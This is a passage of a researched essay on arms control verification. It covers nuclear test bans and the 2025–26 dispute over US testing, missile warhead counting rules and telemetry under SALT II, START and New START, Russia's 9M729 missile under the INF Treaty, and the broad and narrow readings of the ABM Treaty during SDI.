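He also described a simpler alternative called custodianship, in which a state replaces critical parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not they show wear. He expected either method to keep weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades. He worried about the temptation to change the materials or manufacture of parts that nobody can fully test, and then to trust computer calculations that show no difference. His example was casting plutonium parts that factories had previously made from rolled metal.

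During the test-ban talks of the late 1970s, American opponents of a ban argued that old and rebuilt weapons would need an occasional full-scale test. The people responsible for the weapons think this has so far proved wrong. Corden and Hafemeister (2014), in *Nuclear proliferation and testing*, report that the laboratories put the minimum lifetime of a weapon's plutonium core at 85 to 100 years. They also cite a 2012 National Academies study that found the United States could maintain its weapons without explosions as long as it kept paying for skilled staff, inspections and modern factories. Nobody has checked these judgements by exploding an old weapon, but the evidence for them is about as good as it could be without such a test.

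### Why a ban binds newcomers more tightly

States entered the moratorium with very unequal experience. Kimball counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 each for Britain and China, six for North Korea, three for India and two for Pakistan. (Pakistan says it set off six devices, but it did so on two days.)

Experienced states would also learn more from the same illegal test. A 2002 National Academies table, which Kimball reproduces, lists what newcomers and experienced states could plausibly achieve at different yields. With only subcritical experiments, a newcomer can develop bulky, inefficient fission weapons, while an experienced state also gains some insight into boosted ones. Tests of up to 1 or 2 kilotons, which a state might be able to hide, would let a newcomer modestly improve its fission bombs and an experienced state develop part of the first stage of a hydrogen bomb.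 A newcomer would need larger tests, which it probably could not hide, to develop a working hydrogen bomb.

The ban's effect on the experienced states is more disputed. Mian doubts that it significantly constrains anyone. The US government interprets the treaty as permitting new types of weapon, and since 2015 US law has required the laboratories to keep practising how to design and produce them. France's nuclear establishment describes its current air-launched warhead as the first in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated by simulation and laboratory tests. A British government review in 2013 estimated that a new ballistic missile warhead would take 17 years to develop and produce without nuclear testing.

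The 2012 National Academies study was more favourable to the ban. It concluded that experienced states were unlikely to deploy new strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had already tested, unless they carried out several multi-kiloton explosions. This is compatible with most of Mian's examples, because a warhead can be new and still resemble its tested predecessors. The X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which the United States worked on in the 1980s, is well outside that range, and Garwin thought no state could develop one under a test ban.

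Pakistan is the hardest case for defenders of the test ban. It has tested very little, yet it has deployed cruise missiles and a short-range battlefield missile that probably carry warheads unlike those it tested in 1998. Mian infers this partly from the slimness of the cruise missiles and partly from a retired general's remarks. This shows at most that Pakistan is willing to field warheads it has not tested, and is little evidence of whether they would work. But a rival can hardly count on them to fail, so even a doubtful weapon may have much of the deterrent value of a proven one.

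### Quality and quantity

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* argues that the expiry makes the test moratorium more important. It distinguishes treaties like New START, which limit the quantity of weapons, from a test ban, which limits their quality.

China is a good check on this distinction because no treaty caps its arsenal and it has declared no nuclear test since 1996. Corden and Hafemeister put its stockpile at 250 warheads in 2013. SIPRI estimated about 600 in January 2025, and in December 2025 the US Defense Department expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. By these estimates, the stockpile more than doubled in about 12 years while China officially observed a moratorium on testing.

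The American allegation that China tested secretly in 2020 does little to change this. According to Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the 2012 National Academies study found that tests of 1 to 100 tonnes could help China modernise its arsenal and develop low-yield weapons. New kinds of strategic weapon would still require much larger explosions. Outsiders do not know exactly which designs China is now producing, but it needs factories and fissile material, not another test, to build hundreds more of a warhead it tested before 1996.

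A test ban limits the confidence a state can have in new weapon designs. It may also limit how many weapons a newcomer can build if it is short of plutonium or enriched uranium, because one purpose of testing was to learn how to make a weapon with less of this material. The ban does not limit how many weapons a state can build if it already has an efficient, tested design.

### The dispute over resuming American tests

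In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis," but he did not specify what kind of test. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Other officials have suggested otherwise. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said that the country would return to testing, though not to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere (ARY News, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*).

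The yield of US tests would depend heavily on which foreign tests the United States intends to match. The Hoover Institution notes that matching the very small supercritical experiments that Washington attributes to Russia could mean yields of up to about 2 kilograms of TNT. Matching the alleged Chinese test of 2020 could mean 10 tonnes or more, about 5,000 times as much.

The main argument for resuming nuclear tests is that if Russia and China are testing above zero yield, the United States is bound by a rule that its rivals ignore. In August 2026 Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). Some supporters have other reasons. The Congressional Research Service quotes a former Trump official who wanted to test new weapons to stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles,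 and others who thought in 2020 that a test might help in arms control negotiations.

The technical case for testing is much weaker. Jill Hruby used to run the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads. She accepts that low-yield tests would provide some extra information but says stewardship does not need them (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The Hoover Institution found that no US official had argued that testing was technically necessary. Brandon Williams, the current head of the NNSA, told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing.

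Opponents also argue that a new round of tests would help America's rivals more than America. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, says Russia and China have more to learn because they have fewer past tests and weaker computing tools. The 2012 National Academies study partly supports him. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the study found that very small supercritical tests could be of some benefit to Russia but of limited value to the United States, and it made no specific finding for China. Hecker's argument would be weaker if Russia and China were already learning what they need from secret tests, but very small explosions would teach them only a limited amount. The mutual monitoring of test sites that the Biden administration offered would serve reciprocity better than new tests, if Russia and China could be persuaded to accept it.

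American law is no longer much of an obstacle to nuclear testing. A 1992 statute banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and several countries have tested since then. The official goal is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. Kimball estimates that a simple demonstration would take at least 18 months to prepare, and a test that yields useful data would take 36 months or more.

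By mid-November 2026 the United States had announced no nuclear explosion. According to NNSA (2026), it carried out its detection experiment with chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, said on 15 November that Moscow would answer any nuclear test with proportionate measures, and that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

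## How did missile treaties use flight tests to limit what satellites could not count?

Satellites can count missile silos fairly well, because each silo is a large, fixed hole with a heavy lid, but they cannot see what is under the lid. This hardly mattered while every missile carried a single warhead, since the number of silos gave the number of warheads. In 1970, however, the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads each, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

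Herbert Scoville, a former assistant director of the CIA, told a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that a state could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile (quoted in Potter, 1977, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*). To detect this, inspectors would have to look inside the missile's nose or X-ray it at close range before the host could swap the contents. Scoville expected the Soviet Union to refuse such inspections and doubted that the United States could accept them.

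Satellites could not count the warheads on a missile, so the two governments used flight tests. They could watch how many warheads a missile released over a test range, and then treat every missile of that type as carrying that number.

### What a flight test gives away

A missile's main engines burn for a few minutes and drop away. On missiles that can hit several separate targets, this leaves a small platform with its own engines and computer, called a dispenser or "bus". The dispenser points itself at one target and releases a reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. It then changes course slightly and releases the next one at a different target. Warheads delivered this way are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Some older missiles also carried several warheads, but they all fell around the same target.

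MIRVs worried strategists because they seemed to give an advantage to whoever fired first. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but a single missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five.

Testing a dispenser in flight is hard to hide. Potter relies here on the defence analyst Ted Greenwood, who described how the United States watched Soviet tests with land-based radars, satellites, ships and aircraft. Ships and aircraft near where the reentry vehicles came down had the best view, since their radar and cameras could pick out each vehicle.

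The other main source was telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a flight test. Engineers need these to learn how the missile performed, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick them up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry can reveal the missile's launch weight, how long its fuel burned and how many times it manoeuvred to release a reentry vehicle. It also helps analysts work out the throw-weight, the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the dispenser and any decoys.

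A state could try to confuse observers. Greenwood thought an independently targetable system might be mistaken for the older kind if its warheads landed close together. A state might also release only one warhead per test, but Potter did not think this would work, because observers could probably detect even a single release from a dispenser, and a flight that never used the dispenser would leave the most important part untested.

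### SALT II: one test counts for the whole type

In 1974 American and Soviet leaders meeting at Vladivostok agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 for missiles with MIRVs. The American negotiators wanted to count every missile of a type as having MIRVs once any missile of that type had flown successfully with them. This would include the large SS-18 missiles that the Soviet Union had deployed with single warheads. Soviet negotiators resisted, but Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, called the rule non-negotiable.

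The 1979 SALT II agreement (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) adopted a type rule, which treats every missile or launcher of a type as having the capability shown in that type's tests. The agreement allowed each side up to 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

The treaty also listed the largest number of reentry vehicles that each existing type of land-based missile had carried in a test: ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, four for the SS-17 and seven for the American Minuteman III. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more than the number listed for its type.

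Suppose a state has 100 silos for a missile type it once tested with ten warheads. Under SALT II, these count as 100 launchers of missiles with MIRVs, even if each missile holds only one warhead. The treaty did not limit total warheads, but the rival could work out that these silos might lawfully hold up to 1,000. A later treaty, START, made this multiplication the official way to count warheads.

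The type rule can greatly overstate what a state has deployed. In June 1979 the United States declared 550 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs, all for Minuteman III. At seven warheads each, the number tested, those missiles could have carried 3,850. The United States had never deployed the missile with more than three, so the true number was at most 1,650. American negotiators added a statement that the country would not test or deploy Minuteman III with more than three warheads while the treaty lasted.

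SALT II needed several other rules to stop the parties from evading this one. A dispenser could perform the manoeuvres for aiming and releasing a warhead without releasing one, so the treaty limited the number of these manoeuvres in a test as well as the number of actual releases. It also barred the parties from fitting existing land-based multiple-warhead missiles with lighter reentry vehicles than those missiles had already flown, since lighter ones would leave room for more.

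Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based long-range missile, with at most ten warheads. The limit for that type then became the largest number of warheads it had carried in its first 25 test flights, or in all its test flights before deployment if there were fewer. A missile counted as new if it differed from earlier types in its kind of propellant or number of stages, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight.

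A type rule also requires observers to know which type of missile each silo holds. Jan Lodal, an analyst whom Potter cites, pointed out that silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II needed only minor changes to launch Minuteman III. SALT II required that new or converted launchers for missiles with MIRVs look different from other launchers, but it exempted construction already under way.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, so the treaty did not enter into force. Its method of counting outlived it.

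### START: warheads as a unit of account

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, known as START, limited each side to a total of 6,000 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, with at most 4,900 on missiles, according to the treaty text reproduced by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor. For each existing missile type, the parties agreed on a number of warheads per missile and recorded it in a shared database.

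The legal commentary that the US government published with START, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes a "warhead" under the treaty as a unit of account and not a physical object. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 of its heaviest missiles, which counted as 3,080 warheads because the agreed figure was ten per missile. 100 silos for these missiles would count as 1,000 warheads even if every missile carried only one. They would still count as 1,000 if some of the silos were empty, because START treated every deployed launcher as containing a missile.

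START let the parties lower the number of warheads counted for some missile types, though not for the heaviest missiles. A state that had removed warheads from its missiles could put them back, which created a risk of breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability. The treaty therefore limited these reductions to 1,250 warheads on each side. If a state took more than two warheads off a missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

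SALT II had listed the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, at seven warheads. In 1990 the Soviet Union said it had cut every missile to three and destroyed all the platforms built for seven. The United States agreed, as a special arrangement, to count three. In return, the four missing warheads on each missile used up part of the Soviet allowance for reductions.

For new types, START went back to flight tests. Each missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its type had flown, including simulated releases. This gave a state a reason to test a missile with fewer warheads than it could carry. To deal with this, the negotiators set a minimum that depended on the missile's throw-weight:

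minimum count = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

The official count was this minimum or the largest number tested, whichever was higher. The first row of the table is based on an example in the US commentary, which gives the two weights. The other rows change the test programme for the same missile, which has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms.

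| Largest number of warheads tested | Lightest reentry vehicle tested | Minimum under the 40 per cent rule | Official count per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 kg | 440 ÷ 100 = 4.4, so 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 kg | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 300 kg | 440 ÷ 300 = 1.5, so 1 | 1 |

Modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for the dispenser, its fuel and its guidance equipment. The Soviet Union insisted on a 40 per cent rule because some of its designs were less efficient. In the first row, a 50 per cent rule would have given a count of five.

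The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A state could test a missile with one heavy reentry vehicle and get a count of one, even if the missile had room for several light ones. The formula would ignore a light reentry vehicle that had flown only on another type of missile. But to exploit this, the state would have to deploy a combination it had never tested, and inspectors might find it. START let each side inspect deployed missiles up to ten times a year to check that they carried no more warheads than the official count.

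### Who decides what a rival may hear?

The type rules gave each side a strong interest in the other's telemetry, but SALT II did a poor job of protecting access to it. The treaty allowed a state to encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. As the Congressional Research Service points out, it did not list the measurements that verification required, so the testing state decided what to encrypt. The other side could not easily object, because it had to know what a hidden measurement was before it could prove that the measurement mattered.

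START replaced this judgement with a nearly complete ban on concealing test data. The testing side still chose which measurements to make on board, but it had to broadcast all of them, without encrypting them or jamming the signal. It also could not use a narrow beam that only its own receivers would catch, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery.

Even an open broadcast is of limited use to someone who does not know what each number measures. START's telemetry protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, gave the testing side 50 days after each flight to hand over recordings and an explanation of how to read them. It had to provide enough information for the other side to work out when each stage and reentry vehicle separated. It also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than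 a tenth of a metre per second squared. Analysts can divide the engine's thrust by the acceleration to get the missile's mass, which helps them estimate the throw-weight.

Washington and Moscow also had to give each other machines that could play the tapes. An annex lists the equipment by model number, down to the connecting cables, and each side could send a team to install it in the other's country.

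START let a state encrypt certain flight-test data, or store it in a capsule, on up to eleven flights a year. The state could encrypt only measurements from the front section of the missile, and only after that section had separated from the dispenser or the final stage. Data on the stages and the dispenser had to stay open. A state could therefore hide much of how its reentry vehicles behaved on the way down, but not how many the missile had released. This rule seems sensible, since the treaty limited the number of warheads and not the quality of their design.

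### Counting the warheads themselves

When the two countries negotiated New START in 2010, Russia did not want to keep exchanging telemetry. It was developing new missiles, while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have given away more than it received. They compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches on each side, at most five a year. The treaty had no general ban on encrypting telemetry.

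The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the United States did not need flight-test data to verify New START's limits. The treaty did not restrict throw-weight, and it did not base a missile's warhead count on the number tested. Each side declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors could then choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

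Counting the warheads actually on each missile was more accurate than a type rule, because a missile with one warhead counted as one even if its type had been tested with more. But it required each side to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases, whereas national technical means could provide most of the evidence for a type rule. If inspections stopped, neither side could check the other's declarations in the same way.

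In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States then took matching steps. The exchange of telemetry therefore ended about three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

When New START expired, its limits on deployed weapons ended, as did each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means, and not to conceal missiles at test ranges. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that the two countries were not negotiating new limits, although President Trump had called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Each country can still watch the other's flight tests from outside, but New START no longer obliges either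 to make this easier.

### Was 1970 the last chance to ban multiple warheads?

Many arms control experts came to see the MIRV as a missed opportunity. Scoville argued that other states could verify a ban on testing MIRVs but not a ban on deploying them. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had to agree on a ban before either finished its tests, because a state with a proven system could hide it inside ordinary-looking missiles.

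Potter argued that a ban on further tests could still work after a missile was deployed, and he called the opposite view a myth. Armed forces keep testing missiles long after the design is finished, to find faults caused by ageing and to confirm that the missiles still fly accurately. If the tests stopped, commanders would gradually lose confidence in the system and want to replace it with one they could test. Other states could verify the ban by watching for flight tests, as they always had. Potter suggested requiring advance notice and agreed flight paths to make this easier.

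Scoville's evidence came mostly from US congressional hearings. By October 1975 the Air Force had launched 38 Minuteman III missiles in operational tests, and it planned seven more a year. It had averaged 43 launches a year across all its long-range missiles since 1961. It told senators that cutting this to between five and ten a year would seriously weaken its ability to find defects and reduce its confidence in the missiles. Scoville had also noted that the military still wanted further test flights of one submarine missile more than five years after its development had ended.

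Potter wanted to ban the tests only for land-based missiles. Submarines were hard to find, so he thought extra warheads on them helped a country retaliate and made a first strike less attractive. He also expected less resistance to a partial ban, since both navies were in the middle of large MIRV programmes.

The proposal would probably have slowed improvements in accuracy, but it is less clear that it would have removed the warheads already in place. The Air Force was defending its test budget when it warned about fewer launches, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger. It also already accepted considerable uncertainty, since it had never fully tested its land-based missiles from their operational silos and instead shipped them to a test range in California. Potter counted this as one more reason for commanders to lose confidence, but it also suggests that commanders could trust a missile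 under conditions they had never tried.

Potter acknowledged that a loss of accuracy matters a great deal if the target is a hardened silo but much less if it is a city, so a government that mainly wanted to threaten cities could keep its ageing MIRVs for a long time. The Air Force had hinted that it might make up for lower reliability by deploying more of them, though Potter doubted that Congress would allow it.

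Potter's argument also changes what the ban covers. Scoville had claimed that outsiders could not check whether a deployed missile had MIRVs. Potter's proposal would not have changed that, so governments could still have worried about hidden warheads. It would have let outsiders check that nobody was testing MIRVs, in the hope that the owners would then give them up.

Scoville based his argument on the belief that neither side would let inspectors near its warheads. This was reasonable in 1970, but by 1991 both sides had agreed to such inspections. The claim that the chance had passed was therefore true only for a ban that relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. A ban with inspections became possible later, after politics had changed.

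### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

Under the type rules in SALT II and START, if one missile had done something, others of the same type were assumed able to do it. The dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, depended on whether two sets of test flights had involved the same type of missile.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not ban similar missiles for ships and aircraft, and their developers needed somewhere to test them. The treaty therefore let a state test such a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile on the ground.

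The fullest public version of the American accusation is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to Coats, Russia probably began secret development of the 9M729 by the mid-2000s and had completed a full series of flight tests by 2015. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

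On their own, the long flights were legal if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft, and the short flights were legal if the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres. But if one missile made both, the long flights would show that it had the prohibited range, and the short flights would show that it could be fired from a vehicle on the ground. Together they would show that it was a banned ground-launched missile, even though Russia had never flown it over a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

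Coats thought that Russia had arranged the tests this way on purpose. It was developing other cruise missiles that the treaty allowed at the same site, and it probably expected them to provide cover. He said that Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729 by late 2018.

Russia denied breaking the treaty. According to Coats, it did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian designation. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the 9M729 was a modified version of the 9M728, a shorter-range missile in the Iskander system. He said that Russia had tested the 9M729 to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

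This defence was weak even if the figure was correct. The INF Treaty banned missiles that could fly more than 500 kilometres, whether or not they had ever done so. A missile that could fly farther on a full tank will fly only a short distance on a half-empty one. Ryabkov said that the United States had raised this possibility and that Russia had responded by explaining features of the fuel system that ruled it out.

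In January 2019 the Russian foreign and defence ministries showed the 9M729's launch container, its launcher and a cutaway diagram of the missile at a briefing in Moscow. They said the missile had the same engine and fuel tank as the older one but a heavier warhead and different guidance, which made it 53 centimetres longer and reduced its range from 490 to 480 kilometres. But a diagram cannot prove what is inside a real missile, and a larger fuel tank could also explain the extra length.

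Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the INF limit, a claim that would have been easier to check. If it covered all the launches there, it contradicted Coats. But the table of tests that Russia displayed left out naval missiles, and Russia must have tested its ship-launched Kalibr cruise missile somewhere. The table might therefore have omitted long flights from the fixed launcher.

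Russia had a legal explanation for the long flights if they were tests of the Kalibr. The American case depended on the claim that the missile was the 9M729. Coats said that the United States had given Russia detailed information about the flights and that Russia refused to answer questions about them. Neither government published flight records that would let outsiders decide. The United States could have replied to Matveyevsky with the date and distance of one long flight and some evidence of which missile made it, though this might have revealed how it collected intelligence.

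The American account is specific and explains why Russia might have used two launchers. Russia's long silence about the missile also counts against Russia. But the public evidence does not show that the same missile made both kinds of flight, and the accusation depends on that. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

The exemption for fixed launchers was unusually hard to police because it depended on where a state intended to put a missile, which radar cannot detect. SALT II had handled a similar problem by treating a cruise missile as long-range if any missile of its type was, unless it had visible differences from the long-range type. A similar rule for the INF exemption could have required naval missiles tested on land to look different from ground-launched ones. States could also have agreed to test the two at separate sites. Either rule would have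 made the Russian programme that Coats described harder to disguise, though a state could still have hidden a larger fuel tank inside a missile that looked familiar.

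## Where does permitted research end and a banned test begin?

In the 9M729 dispute, both governments agreed that a missile flight is a test. For other weapons, it is less clear what counts as a test. An engineer developing a single laser weapon may fire a laser at a metal plate in a laboratory, then at a rocket over a test range, then at a missile from orbit. A treaty that bans testing the weapon has to specify which of these experiments are illegal.

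Negotiators can draw the line at a stage of development, for example by allowing work until it leaves the laboratory. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 drew its main line by stage. Negotiators can also ban whatever causes an effect that outsiders can observe, such as debris in orbit. *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons* (Liemer and Chyba, 2010) proposed this approach.

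### Why the ABM Treaty left laboratories alone

The ABM Treaty was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so if one built a nationwide defence, the other was likely to build more missiles.

The Department of State (1972) explained the terms in a letter to President Nixon two weeks after the signing. Each country could defend two areas, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. It could also develop and test fixed, land-based defences at agreed test ranges. Article V banned both from developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences.

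The treaty banned work on these systems well before the deployment stage because a state could have deployed them quickly. Mobile launchers and radars need little site preparation, and weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. If the treaty had banned only deployment, a state could have legally finished and tested a nationwide defence, then deployed it before its rival could respond.

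The treaty did not restrict research, since neither side could easily check what happened in the other's laboratories. American negotiators took "development" to begin after research, when a prototype or breadboard (a rough working model) left the laboratory and was ready for field testing. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this, but the two sides never agreed on a written definition.

Even some people who wanted more freedom to build defences understood "development" in much the same way. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, said that development essentially begins when testing begins.

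This put the legal line roughly where national technical means, which the treaty relied on for verification, became useful. But a state could legally spend years developing a space-based weapon indoors while its rival guessed how close the weapon was to completion.

### What does "tested in an ABM mode" mean?

Both countries also had missiles for shooting down aircraft, and a good enough one might stop a long-range missile too. The United States wanted the treaty to cover any system "capable of" countering long-range missiles. The Soviet Union preferred "designed to", because it feared having to count some 10,000 air-defence missiles as missile defences. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they compromised on "a system to counter" long-range missiles, which left open whether capability or intention mattered.

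Article VI dealt with most of this problem. It forbade the parties to give other systems the ability to counter long-range missiles or to test them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. In April 1972 the American delegation stated what it understood the phrase to mean:

| Equipment | Counts as tested in an ABM mode if |
|---|---|
| Launcher | It launches an ABM interceptor |
| Missile | It flies against a target with the flight path of a long-range missile, or as part of a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range, or to an altitude that air defence would not require |
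| Radar | It takes measurements on such a target during reentry, or as part of a test of an ABM interceptor or radar |

The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation.

A foreign government could check much of this list from outside without knowing what the engineers were trying to achieve. It needed to know how high the missile flew, what path the target took and what else was operating at the range. In this part of the treaty, then, the line already depended on observable events.

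The statement was American, so it did not bind Moscow. In 1978 the two countries reached an agreement on the phrase in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about compliance. One provision, described in the Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense*, covered systems that would not otherwise count as missile defences. Such a system was deemed to have been tested as one if its target flew like a long-range missile "over the portions of the flight trajectory involved in such testing". The target could therefore be a shorter-range missile, as long as the relevant part of its flight resembled that of a long-range one.

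The Heritage Foundation objected that defenders of the treaty would use such rules to stop tests even against missiles that were undeniably not long-range. The objection has some merit, because the treaty did not restrict defences against those missiles. A rule based on flight paths is easier to check than one based on purpose, but it will also prohibit some harmless tests when shorter-range missiles fly like long-range ones.

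The rule for early-warning radars was simpler. A new one had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where it would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. Satellite images can show where a large radar stands and which way it faces, and building one takes years. The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. It eventually admitted that this violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle the radar.

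### The 1985 dispute over space-based defences

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and other weapons, many of which would have to be based in space.

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new physical concepts. Irish (1986) reports in *SDI and the ABM Treaty* that senior officials had adopted this view in a closed meeting two days earlier. After protests from Congress and allies, George Shultz, the secretary of state, announced a compromise on 14 October. He said the new reading was "fully justified" but the United States would keep to the old one.

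The two readings differed mainly over which technologies the limits covered, and not much over where research ended. On the broad reading, the ban on developing and testing space-based defences covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, so the United States could test a laser in orbit but not deploy it. On the narrow reading, the ban covered any technology that could do the same job.

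The broad reading began with the treaty's definition of an ABM system. The treaty defines it as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took the list as part of the definition, so a laser would not count as an ABM system.

He had better support in Agreed Statement D, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of the signing. It provides that if systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", specific limits on them would be subject to discussion. This appears to accept that states might create such systems, which would be odd if the treaty had already banned them. The only obligation the statement mentions is the one not to deploy.

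Sofaer found further support in the secret negotiating record. De Tar (1988) recounts in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that President Nixon had instructed his negotiators not to invite detailed discussion of future systems, and that the Soviets were reluctant to discuss them at all. Sofaer concluded that the Americans had wanted limits on developing and testing future systems but had not obtained them.

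Supporters of the broad reading also argued, on practical grounds, that a space weapon is hard to judge if nobody may test it in space. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a 1987 item in the Congressional Record, warned that the narrow reading would reduce SDI to an endless research programme.

Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the treaty defines an ABM system by what it does, and that its list of components only records what such systems contained in 1972. Harbour (1989) points out in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that Agreed Statement D contains the phrase "ABM systems based on other physical principles". This phrase would make no sense if "ABM system" covered only 1972 technology.

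The narrow reading can also explain why Agreed Statement D mentions future systems. The treaty let both sides develop and test fixed, land-based defences of any kind, so a state could lawfully have built a ground-based laser at a test range. The statement made clear that the state could not then deploy the laser without a further agreement.

In 1972 the Soviet Union was strong in existing missile-defence technology, while the United States was better at inventing new kinds. John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had helped draft the treaty, therefore thought the broad reading absurd. It implied that Soviet negotiators had agreed to a permanent ban on the technology they were good at while leaving the Americans free to develop and test new kinds.

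De Tar cites several statements made while the Senate was considering the treaty. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told senators that the treaty did not forbid lasers as such but did forbid them in space-based defences. James Buckley, one of only two senators who voted against the treaty, did so because it would prevent the United States from developing a space-based laser. In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn said he had found no statement in these proceedings that explicitly supported the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*.

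Nunn said the negotiating record was also silent because the United States did not want to reveal its secret work on lasers and particle beams. Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators, said he had been in a "Catch 22" because he was supposed to secure an agreement on future systems without describing any.

The narrow reading seems clearly better, though the treaty's text could have been plainer. Irish found the words "currently consisting of" ambiguous and thought neither Sofaer nor Rhinelander had explained them convincingly. He leaned towards the narrow reading because the treaty was of unlimited duration and was meant to help end an arms race, which it could hardly do if it ignored new technology.

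The State Department's 1972 letter is stronger evidence, because officials wrote it 13 years before anyone had a reason to argue about lasers. It says the treaty defines an ABM system "in terms of its function", which contradicts Sofaer's main premise. But the letter also supports him a little, because its passage on future systems mentions only a ban on deploying them.

The broad reading would also have allowed the Soviet Union to develop and test the same kinds of weapon. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office had originated that reading, agreed with this when asked.

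The Reagan administration never put the broad reading into practice. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow one. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on condition that no future president could reinterpret it in a way that contradicted what officials had told senators. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. The question lapsed when the United States left the treaty, after giving notice on 13 December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

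### When is a laser not a component?

Even under the narrow reading, the United States could test a great deal in space if it described the equipment carefully. The treaty restricted missile-defence systems and their components, so the Defense Department held that it could field-test a device too limited to replace an interceptor, a launcher or a radar.

Zenith Star, a space-based laser experiment planned in the late 1980s, shows how far this argument could be taken. With a laser of about two megawatts and a four-metre mirror, it would have been bright enough to destroy an unprotected missile hundreds of kilometres away, and it was to fire at accelerating rockets. In a 1988 memorandum, the Defense Department nevertheless found the experiment fully compliant with the treaty.

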